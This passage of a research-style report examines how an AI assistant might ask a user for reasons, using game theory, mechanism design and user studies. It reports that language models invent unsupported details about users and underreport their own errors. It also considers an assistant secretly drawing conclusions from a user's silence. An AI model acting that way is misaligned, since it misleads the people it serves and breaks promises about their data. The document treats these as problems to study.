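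The players who withheld information seem to have anticipated this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected the other player to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. If the same is true of justifications, how often Mara declines to answer will depend on how she expects the assistant to react. This is an extrapolation, because the game involved facts rather than justifications.

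An assistant would also find it hard to learn how suspicious to be, because it rarely gets the feedback that might have corrected the players. Someone who has refused to give a reason seldom supplies it later. But the assistant shouldn't simply copy the ideal player, because everyone in the game knew that the silent player had the information, while Mara may not know her reason or may not have seen the question.

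### What people do when a chatbot asks openly

Zhan and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 502 people each talked to one of 12 chatbots. The researchers had built some of the chatbots to extract personal information, but participants learned this only afterwards. The requests were for facts such as age, job and home town rather than reasons, but the trial shows what people do when they would rather not answer.

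Some participants refused outright. Others gave vague answers. One would say only that he was from Europe, and another gave an age range. Some invented details, including a man who called himself Josh and added that the name was fictitious. Participants were significantly more likely to report giving fake or incomplete information to the chatbots that asked openly and persistently than to an ordinary chatbot that rarely asked. They also found the open requests less relevant and less justified. One participant wanted help with changing jobs and expected questions about his skills, but the chatbot asked for his name and age.

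People may misreport their own lying, so the researchers checked some of the reports against records from the platform that had recruited the participants. They could check 41 people who said they had given false information, and 40 of them had. They could also check 20 people who said they had been truthful, and 17 of them had given details that matched the records. Of the 40 people confirmed to have lied, 33 had talked to a chatbot that asked openly and only 3 to an ordinary one. That contrast overstates the effect of asking openly, because the ordinary chatbot seldom asked people anything and so gave them fewer occasions to lie.

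Asking openly still produced a lot of information, some of it true, and very few unanswered questions. When Zhan and colleagues offered people an optional form before the chat, promising better personalisation in return, only 24% disclosed anything, compared with over 90% of those who talked to the data-seeking chatbots. People seem to find it awkward to leave a question unanswered in conversation, and some who would have left a box on a form empty may have given the chatbot a false answer instead.

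False answers like these are a worse problem than silence for an assistant that asks about reasons, because it has no record to check them against.

### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro and colleagues come closest to showing how people would feel about an assistant that draws conclusions from what they leave out. Their 18 participants, all regular ChatGPT users, each rated about 12 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their chat histories. Participants picked half of these themselves, and the tool added others it had scored as most sensitive.

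The study's 18 participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, with an average rating of 3.97 out of 5, and they rated 77% of them as accurate. But 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but expected. Nobody in the study rated an inference drawn from a refusal to answer, but such an inference would probably be surprising because people who decline to answer believe they have revealed nothing.

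Participants didn't always welcome accurate inferences. Of the 166 inferences they considered accurate, there were 23 they did not consider useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants were also less comfortable with the platform using inferences about their relationships (3.11) than about their interests (4.17). A correct guess about Mara and her father would be in the less welcome category for both usefulness and comfort.

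Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that take actions. An assistant that manages a calendar is somewhere between the platform and the outside tools, because Mara chose it, as people choose a platform, but it acts on what it infers. One participant said he would want to approve such actions, at least at first.

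Some participants who disliked an inference wanted to correct it rather than delete it. Others would let the system keep it but restrict who could use it, or wanted it to expire when the task was over. Monteiro and colleagues propose letting people reject a new inference before the system uses it. The study had 18 participants, all in the United States and most very familiar with AI, so it can't show how common these wishes are. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT may not form the same ones.

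### What models put in the gap

When Mara declines to answer, she presumably expects the assistant to leave the reason blank. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) found in *The Personalization Mirage* that language models often fill in details that users haven't given. Their benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 fictional users with 15 attributes each, such as a job, a diet and a living situation. The researchers gave 12 models three facts about each user and asked for six kinds of personalised text, such as a gift suggestion, a letter of recommendation or a description of the user's home. Another model then judged whether the three facts supported each of the 143,616 claims about the users in these texts.

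Depending on the model, 35 to 49% of the claims went beyond the evidence. Some were stereotypes, such as the assumption that a software engineer has a modern, functional apartment. Claims with no basis were more common than stereotypes, making up 24 to 39% of all claims and 31% on average. A human annotator reviewed a sample of 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge on 95% of them about whether the claim went beyond the evidence.

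The tasks caused some of this. Nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts about their job and hobbies without making things up, and 58% of the claims in those descriptions went beyond what the facts supported. The figure was 27% for gifts, which a model can base on a stated hobby. The judge counted claims even when the task required them, so the overall percentages probably exaggerate how much an assistant would invent in ordinary use.

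The letters of recommendation are more relevant to Mara. In these, 40% of the claims had no support. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the conventions of the genre, since a convincing letter has to mention achievements and so the models supplied some. Convention also shapes a message cancelling a visit, because the recipient expects a reason. Suppose Mara tells the assistant she would rather not say why she is cancelling, then asks it to write to her father. The draft might say that work has been hectic. If she sends it without much thought, her history will contain a reason she never gave, and next month the assistant may treat it as evidence.

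Details that an assistant invents about a user could be hard to remove. In a small pilot with two fictional users, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each went from three facts to more than 120 inferred attributes on average. The instructions encouraged this growth by telling models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, but the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because of a contradiction. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

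Asking a model to check its own work helps only partly. Qwen3-8B, the worst of the 12 at 49%, classed only 13% of its own claims as overreaching. Most of the models were reasonably good at identifying which of their own texts contained more unsupported claims. A developer could use these self-checks to flag texts for review, but shouldn't choose a model because it reports the fewest errors.

Sun and colleagues recommend labelling everything in a stored profile as stated by the user, inferred from identified evidence, or generated without evidence. An assistant could add a label for questions the user declined, which would stop it from guessing the answer later. But if Mara's husband sees the label "declined to say why she cancelled on her father", he can draw his own conclusion. The assistant could avoid this by storing nothing, but it might then ask her again next month.

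### Whether silence should count

An assistant that ignores silence loses information about people's reasons. Suppose 200 people have cancelled a visit, 100 because of work and 100 to avoid it. When asked why, they can decline to answer without consequences. In the first group, 90 say "work" and 10 decline. In the second, 20 say "work", 40 admit they are avoiding the visit and 40 decline. Of the 50 who decline, 80% are avoiding the visit. An assistant that assumes those 50 are evenly split will suggest new dates to many people who don't want one.

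Now suppose that when people decline to give a reason, the assistant starts suggesting that they ring their father. If everyone who would have declined says "work" instead, the results are as follows.

| | Declining has no consequences | The assistant acts on silence |
|---|---|---|
| People who say "work" | 110 | 160 |
| Share of them whom work really kept away | 82% | 63% |
| People who decline | 50 | 0 |

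The assistant can no longer learn anything from silence, and it has also made "work" a less reliable answer. It now wrongly believes 60 of the people who were avoiding a visit, up from 20. So even a developer who cares only about accuracy has a reason to let people decline freely.

The result depends on how many people switch. If only half do, "work" is right 70% of the time and the remaining 25 refusals are still informative, so acting on silence seems easier to defend. None of the studies above varied what happens to people who decline, so the real share is unknown. Some participants gave Zhan and colleagues' chatbots false details, which suggests that some people will switch when they feel pressed. But those participants invented names and ages, which may be easier than inventing a reason.

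The assistant could try to get both benefits by making inferences from silence without telling anyone. Mara would keep declining, and it would stop suggesting dates. This would work until she noticed, and then she would have reason to distrust every other promise it had made about her answers. This kind of inference also made Monteiro and colleagues' participants most uncomfortable.

Fairness is also a reason for a right to decline. When the dinner host treats silence as guilt, a guest who is protecting someone else suffers the same consequences as a guest with something to hide. Mara would have to choose between exposing her brother's finances and accepting a false description of herself.

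A right to decline without penalty means that the assistant acts as if it had never asked. It can treat both explanations as equally likely, without assuming that Mara was busy, and choose an action that suits either, such as asking whether she would like a new date instead of proposing one. She can say no without giving a reason, and the assistant still learns what to do.

The case for inferring reasons from silence is stronger when a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose the assistant also keeps track of Mara's heart medication, and she has skipped four doses and won't say why. It would be reckless to drop the matter, but the assistant can respond to the missed doses, which it has observed, by urging her to call her doctor or pharmacist whatever the reason. If it tells her in advance that it will do this for anyone who misses several doses, she loses nothing by refusing to explain.

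## How much an unverifiable reason can convey when interests partly differ

Mara's assistant is there to serve her, so misleading it seems self-defeating. If she and the assistant had the same goal, a false reason would only make it worse at helping her.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analyse that ideal case in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it, and the robot has to infer this from her actions. She gains nothing by deceiving the robot, though she may still have a reason to act oddly.

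In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. This is her better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

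Making one of each teaches the robot well, though it is a poor guide to what she would make for herself. If the robot expects to be taught, it will correctly conclude that her preference is somewhere near the middle, but if it expects ordinary behaviour, it will conclude that she is exactly indifferent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watched someone steer it around a grid and then steered itself. It did better after a demonstration designed to teach, which visited several good areas, than after one that went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The teaching worked best when the robot modelled the person as acting sensibly but not perfectly. A robot that modelled the person's behaviour as random learned nothing, and one that modelled it as perfect couldn't distinguish between preferences that lead to the same best path. No real people took part, and the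 simulated teacher was programmed with information about how the robot learned.

### Where the shared interest breaks down

The model assumes that a machine has no interests of its own and makes mistakes only because it doesn't know what the person wants. These assumptions can fail in practice for several reasons.

People may mislead an assistant because it learns crudely from their answers, even when its goals don't conflict with theirs. Mara would have welcomed a takeaway suggestion about once a month, but she called her takeaway "a one-off" because she expected the assistant to overreact to the truth. She and the assistant had compatible goals, and she would have had no reason to mislead it if it had been a better learner.

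A better learner wouldn't help if the company behind the assistant had aims that Mara doesn't share. Suppose the company earned a commission on train tickets. If she told the assistant how lonely her father is, it could keep sending her ticket offers, so she would have a reason to sound less keen on visiting than she is.

Other people may also see the person-model, which can make answers less honest or more honest. Mara might admit to the assistant that she rings out of duty, but not if her brother can read the note. *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), describes a model by Farrell and Gibbons in which adding a listener can either prevent honesty or make it possible. Suppose Mara would exaggerate her workload to the assistant, to stop it suggesting calls, and play it down to her brother, so that he doesn't worry. If both read the same answer, exaggerating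 would worry her brother and playing it down would lead the assistant to suggest calls, so the truth may suit her best.

Finally, Mara may have an image concern. Even with a careful assistant and no other readers, she may dislike having "rings out of duty" on record, because she wants to be someone who rings out of affection. The assistant can't satisfy this wish by arranging her calls differently, since the wish is about how she is described.

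### Two answers instead of a hundred

An answer can still convey something when interests differ only partly, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much. Their model covers cheap talk, in which claims can't be verified, so Mara can claim anything, unlike the dinner guests who could prove their excuses.

Suppose she has just rung her father and the assistant asks why. Her reason will suggest how much contact she wants with him. Call this θ, where 0 means a call on his birthday and 1 means a call every day. The assistant considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After hearing her reason, it chooses how much contact to arrange, *a*, and aims to match her wish. Mara would like slightly more than that, because her brother sees the family calendar and she wants to look attentive. Their losses are

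assistant: (*a* − θ)²

Mara: (*a* − θ − 0.1)².

If Mara's wish was 0.4 and the assistant took precise answers at face value, she would claim 0.5 and get exactly what she wanted. If the assistant subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would claim 0.6. No precise scale of answers can work when she adjusts her claims this way, but a coarse one can.

Suppose there are only two answers. "It was his birthday" means that her wish is below some cut-off *c*, and "I wanted to talk to him" means that it is above. The assistant's best response to each is the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 for the first answer and (1 + *c*)/2 for the second. For the answers to keep their meanings, someone exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between them. She would like *c* + 0.1, so this amount has to be equally far from both responses:

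(*c* + 0.1) − *c*/2 = (1 + *c*)/2 − (*c* + 0.1)

*c* = 0.3.

The assistant therefore arranges 0.15 after "his birthday" and 0.65 after "I wanted to talk to him". At the cut-off, Mara would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each. Below the cut-off she prefers 0.15 and above it she prefers 0.65, so she has no reason to give the wrong answer. The assistant has no reason to respond differently either, so economists would call this pair of strategies an equilibrium.

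A third answer doesn't fit on the scale. Under the same indifference condition, each range must be 0.4 wider than the one below it, which is four times the gap between the two parties' aims. Even if the lowest range had no width, three ranges would take up 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long.

For any gap *b*, the cut-off between two answers is 0.5 − 2*b*, which reaches zero when *b* is 0.25. From that point up, even someone who wants almost no contact prefers the higher response, so everyone gives the same answer and the assistant learns nothing. The table shows how quickly this happens as the gap grows. Its last column gives how much asking reduces the assistant's average squared error, compared with not asking.

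| Gap between their aims | Distinct answers | Cut-offs | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | none needed | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none possible | 0% |

These are the most informative outcomes, but they aren't guaranteed. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, that there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything. If the assistant ignores reasons, Mara has no need to choose hers carefully, and if she doesn't choose them carefully, the assistant is right to ignore them.

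Mara is worse off because she is tempted to exaggerate. Her average loss with two answers is 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if she could commit to stating her exact wish and the assistant believed her. She would gladly give up the chance to exaggerate in return for being believed, but the assistant could not verify her promise to do so either.

### Why a vague reason can be more trustworthy

"I wanted to talk to him" is vague, since it covers wishes of any strength from 0.3 to 1, but within the model it is completely reliable. Suppose Mara instead says, "I'd been thinking about him all week, and I'd happily talk every other day." This answer conveys no more than the vague one, because if the assistant responded more strongly to such answers, people with weaker wishes would start giving them too. An assistant that believed the detail would arrange too many calls, so the assistant should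 record such a reason as a range rather than a single value.

"It was his birthday" narrows Mara's wish to a range of 0.3, while "I wanted to talk to him" narrows it only to a range of 0.7. The less flattering answer is more precise because fewer people have a reason to give it. With a gap of 0.2 the contrast is greater, since "his birthday" covers only wishes below 0.1 and "I wanted to talk to him" covers nearly everyone. Blume and colleagues make the same point about messages such as "high" and "low", whose ordinary meanings stay fixed while what a listener can learn from them depends on the speaker's bias. To interpret Mara's reason, the assistant needs to know how far her interests differ from its aim, which it will usually have to guess.

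Comparisons can convey information even when the speaker's and listener's interests partly differ. Wolitzky presents an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and doesn't care which one the customer buys. Praise for either product alone is worthless, because the seller would praise anything. But the seller gains nothing by lying about which product is better, so the customer can believe the comparison. It raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also makes the customer better off.

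Similarly, Mara may overstate how much she wants to be in touch with her father but have no reason to misstate how she prefers to do it. "I rang instead of visiting because we quarrel less on the phone" can be credible about her preference for calls over visits even if she exaggerates how much she misses him. This depends on her being indifferent between calls and visits in every respect except the one she is reporting. If her brother is more impressed by visits, his opinion may decide her answer. Wolitzky has a similar doubt about the theory, because a speaker's small preference could determine the message instead of the truth.

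### People reveal more than the theory allows

The model makes strong assumptions about people. It requires Mara to know exactly what she wants, work out how the assistant will interpret each answer, and feel no discomfort about lying. Economists have tested the theory in laboratory games, but these used numbers and colours instead of justifications, and the listeners were people instead of an AI.

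In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play in pairs. A computer showed the sender a secret number: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender sent the receiver a message about it, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the number, while senders earned most if the action was higher than the number by a known amount. No two students were paired more than once, so they couldn't build trust.

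In the table, each cell gives the correlation that the most informative equilibrium predicts, followed by the one Cai and Wang found.

| Gap | Number and message | Message and action | Number and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

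Messages became less informative as interests diverged, as the theory mainly predicted. But except at the smallest gap, senders revealed more and receivers relied on them more than the theory predicted, which economists call overcommunication. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among participants in Taiwan.

The extra honesty didn't help the receivers much. At the two middle gaps, their actions followed the true number less closely than the theory predicted. At the widest gap, they earned about 66 points a round on average, when they could have earned about 72 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The messages did contain information. When senders said "5", the true number averaged 3.25. Receivers earned less than they could have because they didn't discount the messages enough. An assistant that took people's reasons at face value could make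 the same mistake, even if most of those reasons were partly true.

Why people are more honest than they need to be matters for an assistant, because the reason affects how long their honesty lasts. If people simply dislike lying, they will probably be fairly honest whoever asks. A 2005 experiment by Gneezy supports this explanation, since people passed up gains that required a lie but took the same gains when no lie was involved. But people may instead tell the truth because of what they expect the listener to do, and then their honesty could disappear as they learn more about the listener.

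Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) compared these explanations in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*. In their main game, the sender saw a colour, blue or green, and could say "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver could bet on blue, bet on green or take a safe option. The players' interests differed so much that no information should have got through, but receivers bet on the right colour 47% of the time, against a prediction of zero. To see how people reasoned, the researchers had them play in teams of two and send each other advice before deciding.

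Most senders did what would pay best given how they expected receivers to react. Their truthfulness in a separate task, where they reported to the experimenter and affected no other player, was a poor guide to their truthfulness in the game. Senders also behaved no differently when they knew that a round would count towards the receiver's pay. So it may matter less than one would expect that the receivers were human, at least as far as sympathy for them is concerned. But people may well expect an AI to react differently.

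The game also shows that a vague answer can reveal more than it seems to. Senders who saw blue nearly always said so, while those who saw green mostly said "either", hoping that the receiver would play safe. Those who saw green sent 92% of the "either" messages, so a receiver who knew the pattern could have read the word as "green". About half of receivers took it at face value and chose the safe option. Mara's "it just didn't suit" could reveal as much to an assistant that has heard the phrase from thousands of people.

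If honesty depends on beliefs, experience could reduce it, but the evidence is mixed. Cai and Wang found no clear change over 31 rounds. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private interests compete to influence one receiver, and found that the senders exaggerated more over time. The experiment resembles a couple sharing an assistant, where each partner has to argue against the other and the assistant doesn't know exactly what either wants.

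A listener can correct for exaggeration if it is predictable. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which bigger lies are worse for the speaker. On a scale with no upper limit, everyone exaggerates, but a listener who knows by how much can work out the truth. If everyone who wants a call once a fortnight says "every week", the assistant can halve the number. But people who mean "every week" would then get half the calls they want, so the assistant would have to know which users exaggerate.

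### Dealing with the same assistant for years

Mara will answer her assistant hundreds of times, unlike Cai and Wang's students, who met as strangers. Suppose her wish for contact changes from month to month, and the assistant always finds out afterwards what it was. It could believe her precise answers as long as they turn out to be true. If she is honest, she loses 0.01 a month, because she gets slightly less contact than she would like. Exaggerating would avoid that loss once. If the assistant responded by going back to two coarse answers, her loss would rise to 0.041 a month, so even one month of lost trust would add about three times the loss she had avoided.

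This works only if the assistant can find out whether Mara's reasons are true. It has some chance of checking claims about what she wants. If she says she longs to talk to her father but declines the next four calls, the assistant has reason to doubt her. Claims about why she rang last Tuesday are much harder to test, because the same behaviour could follow either reason. The assistant may also doubt her wrongly. She may decline four calls because she has lost her voice, and an assistant that stopped believing her would be punishing an honest answer.

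A long relationship also gives her new reasons to misreport. If her father falls ill and she wants to speak to him every day, the assistant may take the truth for exaggeration because she has usually said "once a fortnight". She might ask for less than she wants in order to stay believable. And if her wish hardly changes over the years, she has more to gain from exaggerating, because a single success keeps benefiting her.

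The assistant could instead tell Mara in advance what it will do with each answer. Wolitzky notes that a listener who commits to a rule can achieve more outcomes than one who decides after hearing the message. Suppose the assistant promises to arrange exactly as much contact as she asks for. She will ask for 0.1 more than her underlying wish, so the average squared error will be 0.01, compared with 0.031 when the assistant interpreted her two answers as well as it could. Her own loss falls to zero. Even with a gap of 0.25, where interpreting her answers doesn't help, keeping the promise gives an error of 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ignoring her.

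Such a promise would probably affect what people say, since the listeners in Cen and colleagues' music-player experiment changed their behaviour when they read what the algorithm counted. But the assistant has to keep it. If it subtracts 0.1 from Mara's request without telling her and uses the result to advise her on whether to move closer to her father, it is interpreting her answers again, and she will start shaping them again once she notices. The provider could also change the rule in an update, so Mara may reasonably treat the promise as cheap talk until she has seen the assistant keep it for some time.

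As with the takeaway suggestions, an assistant that keeps its promise will know how many calls to arrange, but not why Mara rang.

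## Rewarding truthful answers: what mechanism design offers and where it stops

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests still produce the result the designer wants. If the designer wants truthful answers, the rules must ensure that nobody gains by giving a false one. A simple example is the assistant's promise to arrange exactly as many calls as Mara asks for.

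### What "incentive compatible" means

Let θ stand for something a person privately knows, such as the most she would pay for a ticket, and let *r* be what she reports. The rules turn each report into an outcome *g*(*r*), and *u*(*g*(*r*), θ) is what that outcome is worth to her. The procedure is incentive compatible if, for every θ and every *r*,

*u*(*g*(θ), θ) ≥ *u*(*g*(*r*), θ).

Telling the truth must serve her at least as well as any other report, whatever the truth is. When several people report, the outcome depends on all of them, so economists distinguish two versions of this condition. The stronger version requires honesty to be best for each person whatever the others say, while the weaker version requires this only when the others are honest too.

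A proof of incentive compatibility covers only what *u* includes. If *u* counts only the ticket and the money, the proof doesn't account for what Mara's husband will think of her answer or how her answer will affect the assistant's next question.

The definition also limits how well rules can elicit reasons. Suppose Mara wants no new date for the visit. She might dread a quarrel (D) or find her father dull (F), but in either case she would rank everything the assistant could do in the same order and by the same margins, so one *u* describes both cases. If D is true, incentive compatibility requires *u*(*g*(D)) ≥ *u*(*g*(F)). If F is true, it requires the reverse. Both can hold only if the two outcomes are worth the same to her, so rules can at best make her indifferent between naming the true motive and naming the other. Since few people would want "I find him dull" on record, even a slight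 concern about her image would then determine her answer.

The assistant can use outcomes to tell two reasons apart only if the reasons make people want different things. Someone who dreads a quarrel might welcome a lunch with her brother there to keep the peace, while someone who is bored might not bother. The assistant could offer the lunch and see whether she accepts. It would then learn from her choice, without needing her to state a reason.

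### A price that people have no reason to misstate

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure asks people for the most they would pay for something. Suppose a theatre ticket is worth €30 to Mara. She states a maximum, and a computer then draws a price between €0 and €50, with every price equally likely. If the price is no higher than her maximum, she buys the ticket at that price. Otherwise she gets no ticket and pays nothing.

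| Maximum she states | Chance that she buys | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 40% | €8 |
| €30 | 60% | €9 |
| €40 | 80% | €8 |

If she states €30, she buys 60% of the time and pays €15 on average for something worth €30, so her average gain is €9. If she states €40, she also buys at prices between €30 and €40. This happens 20% of the time and loses her €5 on average, which lowers her average gain by €1. Stating €20 lowers it by the same amount, because she misses worthwhile tickets priced between €20 and €30.

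The procedure works because the buyer's statement determines whether she buys but not what she pays. In ordinary bargaining, people have a reason to name a low figure because doing so can bring the price down.

However, the penalty for a small misstatement is tiny. Being wrong by *d* euros costs *d*²/100 on average in this example, so an error of €1 costs one cent. Now suppose a friend will see Mara's figure, and she would like to pass for a keen theatregoer. If each euro she adds is worth 20 cents to her in the friend's opinion, overstating by *d* brings

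0.2*d* − *d*²/100,

which is greatest when *d* = 10. She states €40, losing €1 on the ticket and gaining the equivalent of €2 in reputation. The procedure is still incentive compatible for someone who cares only about the ticket and the money, but Mara also cares how her figure looks.

### Saving a life, in private and in front of a committee

Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, worked out how people's concern for their image affects two common ways of measuring what they value, then tested their predictions. In a direct question, a person chooses between doing some good and taking a fixed sum of money. In a price list, the person makes the same choice for many sums, and a random draw decides which choice counts. The list gives people the same incentives as the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure and may be easier to understand.

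In their model, someone who states on the list that she would give up as much as *c* to do good can expect

E[(*ve* − *c̃*) · 1(*c̃* ≤ *c*)] + μE[*v* | *c*].

Here *e* is the size of the benefit, *v* is how much she cares about it, and *c̃* is the sum drawn. The first term is her gain or loss when the draw makes her act on her statement. It is greatest when she states her true value, *ve*. The second term represents her image. It multiplies μ, the strength of her wish to look good, by how much an observer who sees *c* would conclude she cares. The observer can also be her later self, who remembers what she did but not quite how she felt.

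Both methods reveal true values without the second term, but with it both can inflate them, by different amounts. Suppose a donation is worth €90 to Bob and €170 to Alice, and Bob wants to seem as generous as she is. If the experimenter offers each of them €100 to forgo the donation, Alice refuses, and Bob can imitate her at a cost of €10. On a list running from €0 to €200, he would have to claim €170, which would cost him €16 on average. If passing for Alice is worth €12 to him, he will pretend when asked directly and be truthful on the list. Bénabou and colleagues call this the discouragement effect.

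When people care strongly about their image, pretending is easier on the list than in response to a direct offer. Turning down a direct offer of €200 would cost Bob €110. Claiming on the list that he would turn down every sum up to €200 would cost him only about €30 on average, because the draw usually produces a smaller sum. If he claims less than the maximum, the draw may also exceed his figure, and then he never has to act on his claim.

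In the experiment, 697 participants at the University of Bonn chose between taking money for themselves and directing €350 to a charity treating tuberculosis in India. The donation was enough to treat five patients and, by the researchers' estimate, save one life on average. Some participants chose between the donation and €100, while others made the choice for each of 21 sums from €0 to €200. In each session, the researchers carried out the decisions of one randomly selected pair.

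They also varied how visible the choices were. In the low-image condition, another participant handed out sealed envelopes, so that not even the experimenters could connect anyone with a decision. In the high-image condition, participants knew that their choices would appear on a wall, that they would have to read them aloud, and that three people would judge their choices. The table shows how many preferred the donation to €100.

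| Method | Low image | High image |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Price list | 48.3% | 71.9% |

Visibility raised giving by 23.6 percentage points on the list but by only 3.7 points under the direct question, and the second increase could easily be due to chance. The direct question produced more giving in the low-image condition, and the list produced more in front of the committee, as the model predicts. Both gaps fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.065 and 0.070). The evidence that visibility raised giving more on the list than under the direct question is stronger (significant at the 1% level). Bénabou and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

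A general quirk of price lists would probably push answers the same way in both conditions, so it is unlikely to explain the reversal. The researchers also ran a version with 366 people and a €35 voucher for the university's shop, where choosing the voucher reveals little about a person's morals. On the price list, 29.8% preferred the voucher to €10, compared with 25.3% when asked directly, a difference that could be due to chance. This version was online and had no committee, so it shows only that the two methods give similar results when image hardly matters.

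None of the four percentages is the true share of people who value the donation at more than €100. Even in the low-image condition, participants knew that an anonymous partner would see their decision and that they would remember it themselves. The share who refused every sum on the list, including €200, rose from 26.4% in that condition to 43.8% in front of the committee. Many of that 43.8% were probably responding to the audience, so the figure alone could mislead a reader into thinking that nearly half the group would put a life above any sum of money.

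These participants made choices without explaining them, but Mara's assistant faces a similar decision about how to ask. To find out how much a visit matters to her, it could ask whether she would give up one particular free afternoon, or ask for the most free time she would give up in a month. In the model, a scale like the second question stays accurate as long as image concerns are weak, so it would suit a question only she will see. If her husband will read the answer, the question about one afternoon may tempt her less to exaggerate.

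The assistant can't easily correct the distortion by charging Mara for flattering answers. The charge would have to match how much she values a good image, which is also private, so she could misreport it too. Keeping other people from seeing her answer would work better, though she would still want to think well of herself.

### Scoring a forecast against what happens

Another approach is to ask Mara for a probability and reward her using a scoring rule, which gives a score for each combination of stated probability and outcome. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) defines a scoring rule as proper if reporting what they believe gives people an expected score at least as high as reporting anything else.

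The logarithmic rule is a standard example. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to whatever then happened. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 70% chance that she will visit her father next month, and she reports *r*. Her expected score is

0.7 log₂ *r* + 0.3 log₂(1 − *r*).

This is greatest when 0.7/*r* = 0.3/(1 − *r*), which gives *r* = 0.7. The table compares this rule with a simpler one that pays her the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

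| Stated chance of a visit | Expected score, logarithmic rule | Expected score, simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.88 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −1.10 | 0.66 |
| 100% | unlimited loss | 0.70 |

The simpler rule rewards her for claiming to be certain, though it looks fair. The logarithmic rule prevents this by punishing confident mistakes severely. Wu and Hartline describe a gentler proper rule, 1 − (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its score never falls below zero.

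Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that rules of this kind work when someone eventually observes the outcome. The assistant will find out whether Mara visits next month, but no later event will reveal why she cancelled last Sunday. If it scored her reason against its own best guess, her safest answer would be whatever she expected it to guess.

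The assistant could try to turn the reason into a forecast. If work kept Mara from visiting her father, she should be likely to visit in a week when the office is quiet. The assistant could ask her how likely that is, and score her answer when such a week arrives. But Mara controls the outcome as well as the forecast. She can say 0%, stay at home and earn a perfect score, so a reward for accurate forecasts could give her another reason not to visit.

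The score would also have to outweigh anything else she could gain by changing her answer. Saying 75% instead of 70% would lower her expected score by less than 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, while saying 90% would lower it by about 0.22. If the assistant sends fewer reminders to people who sound willing, a little exaggeration could easily be worth the loss.

### Comparing people with one another

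Peer prediction compares people's reports with each other, so it doesn't require an observable outcome. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005. Two people privately form judgements of the same thing. The mechanism uses one person's report to predict the other's, then rewards the first person according to how accurate the prediction is.

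Suppose two people eat at the same restaurant. Someone who had a good meal should expect the other diner to have had one with probability 0.8, while someone who had a bad meal should expect this with probability 0.3. The mechanism knows these figures and uses the logarithmic rule. If a diner who had a bad meal says so, the mechanism gives a 30% chance that the other report will be "good". Her expected score is

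0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ −0.88.

If she says her meal was good, the mechanism predicts "good" with probability 0.8, and her expected score falls to

0.3 log₂ 0.8 + 0.7 log₂ 0.2 ≈ −1.72.

Honesty earns a diner a higher score only if the other diner is also honest. If both always say "good", each scores about −0.32, which is better than the average of −0.79 if both are honest. Lu and colleagues cite a similar problem in research on peer grading, where one stable outcome is for all students to take the same low-effort shortcut.

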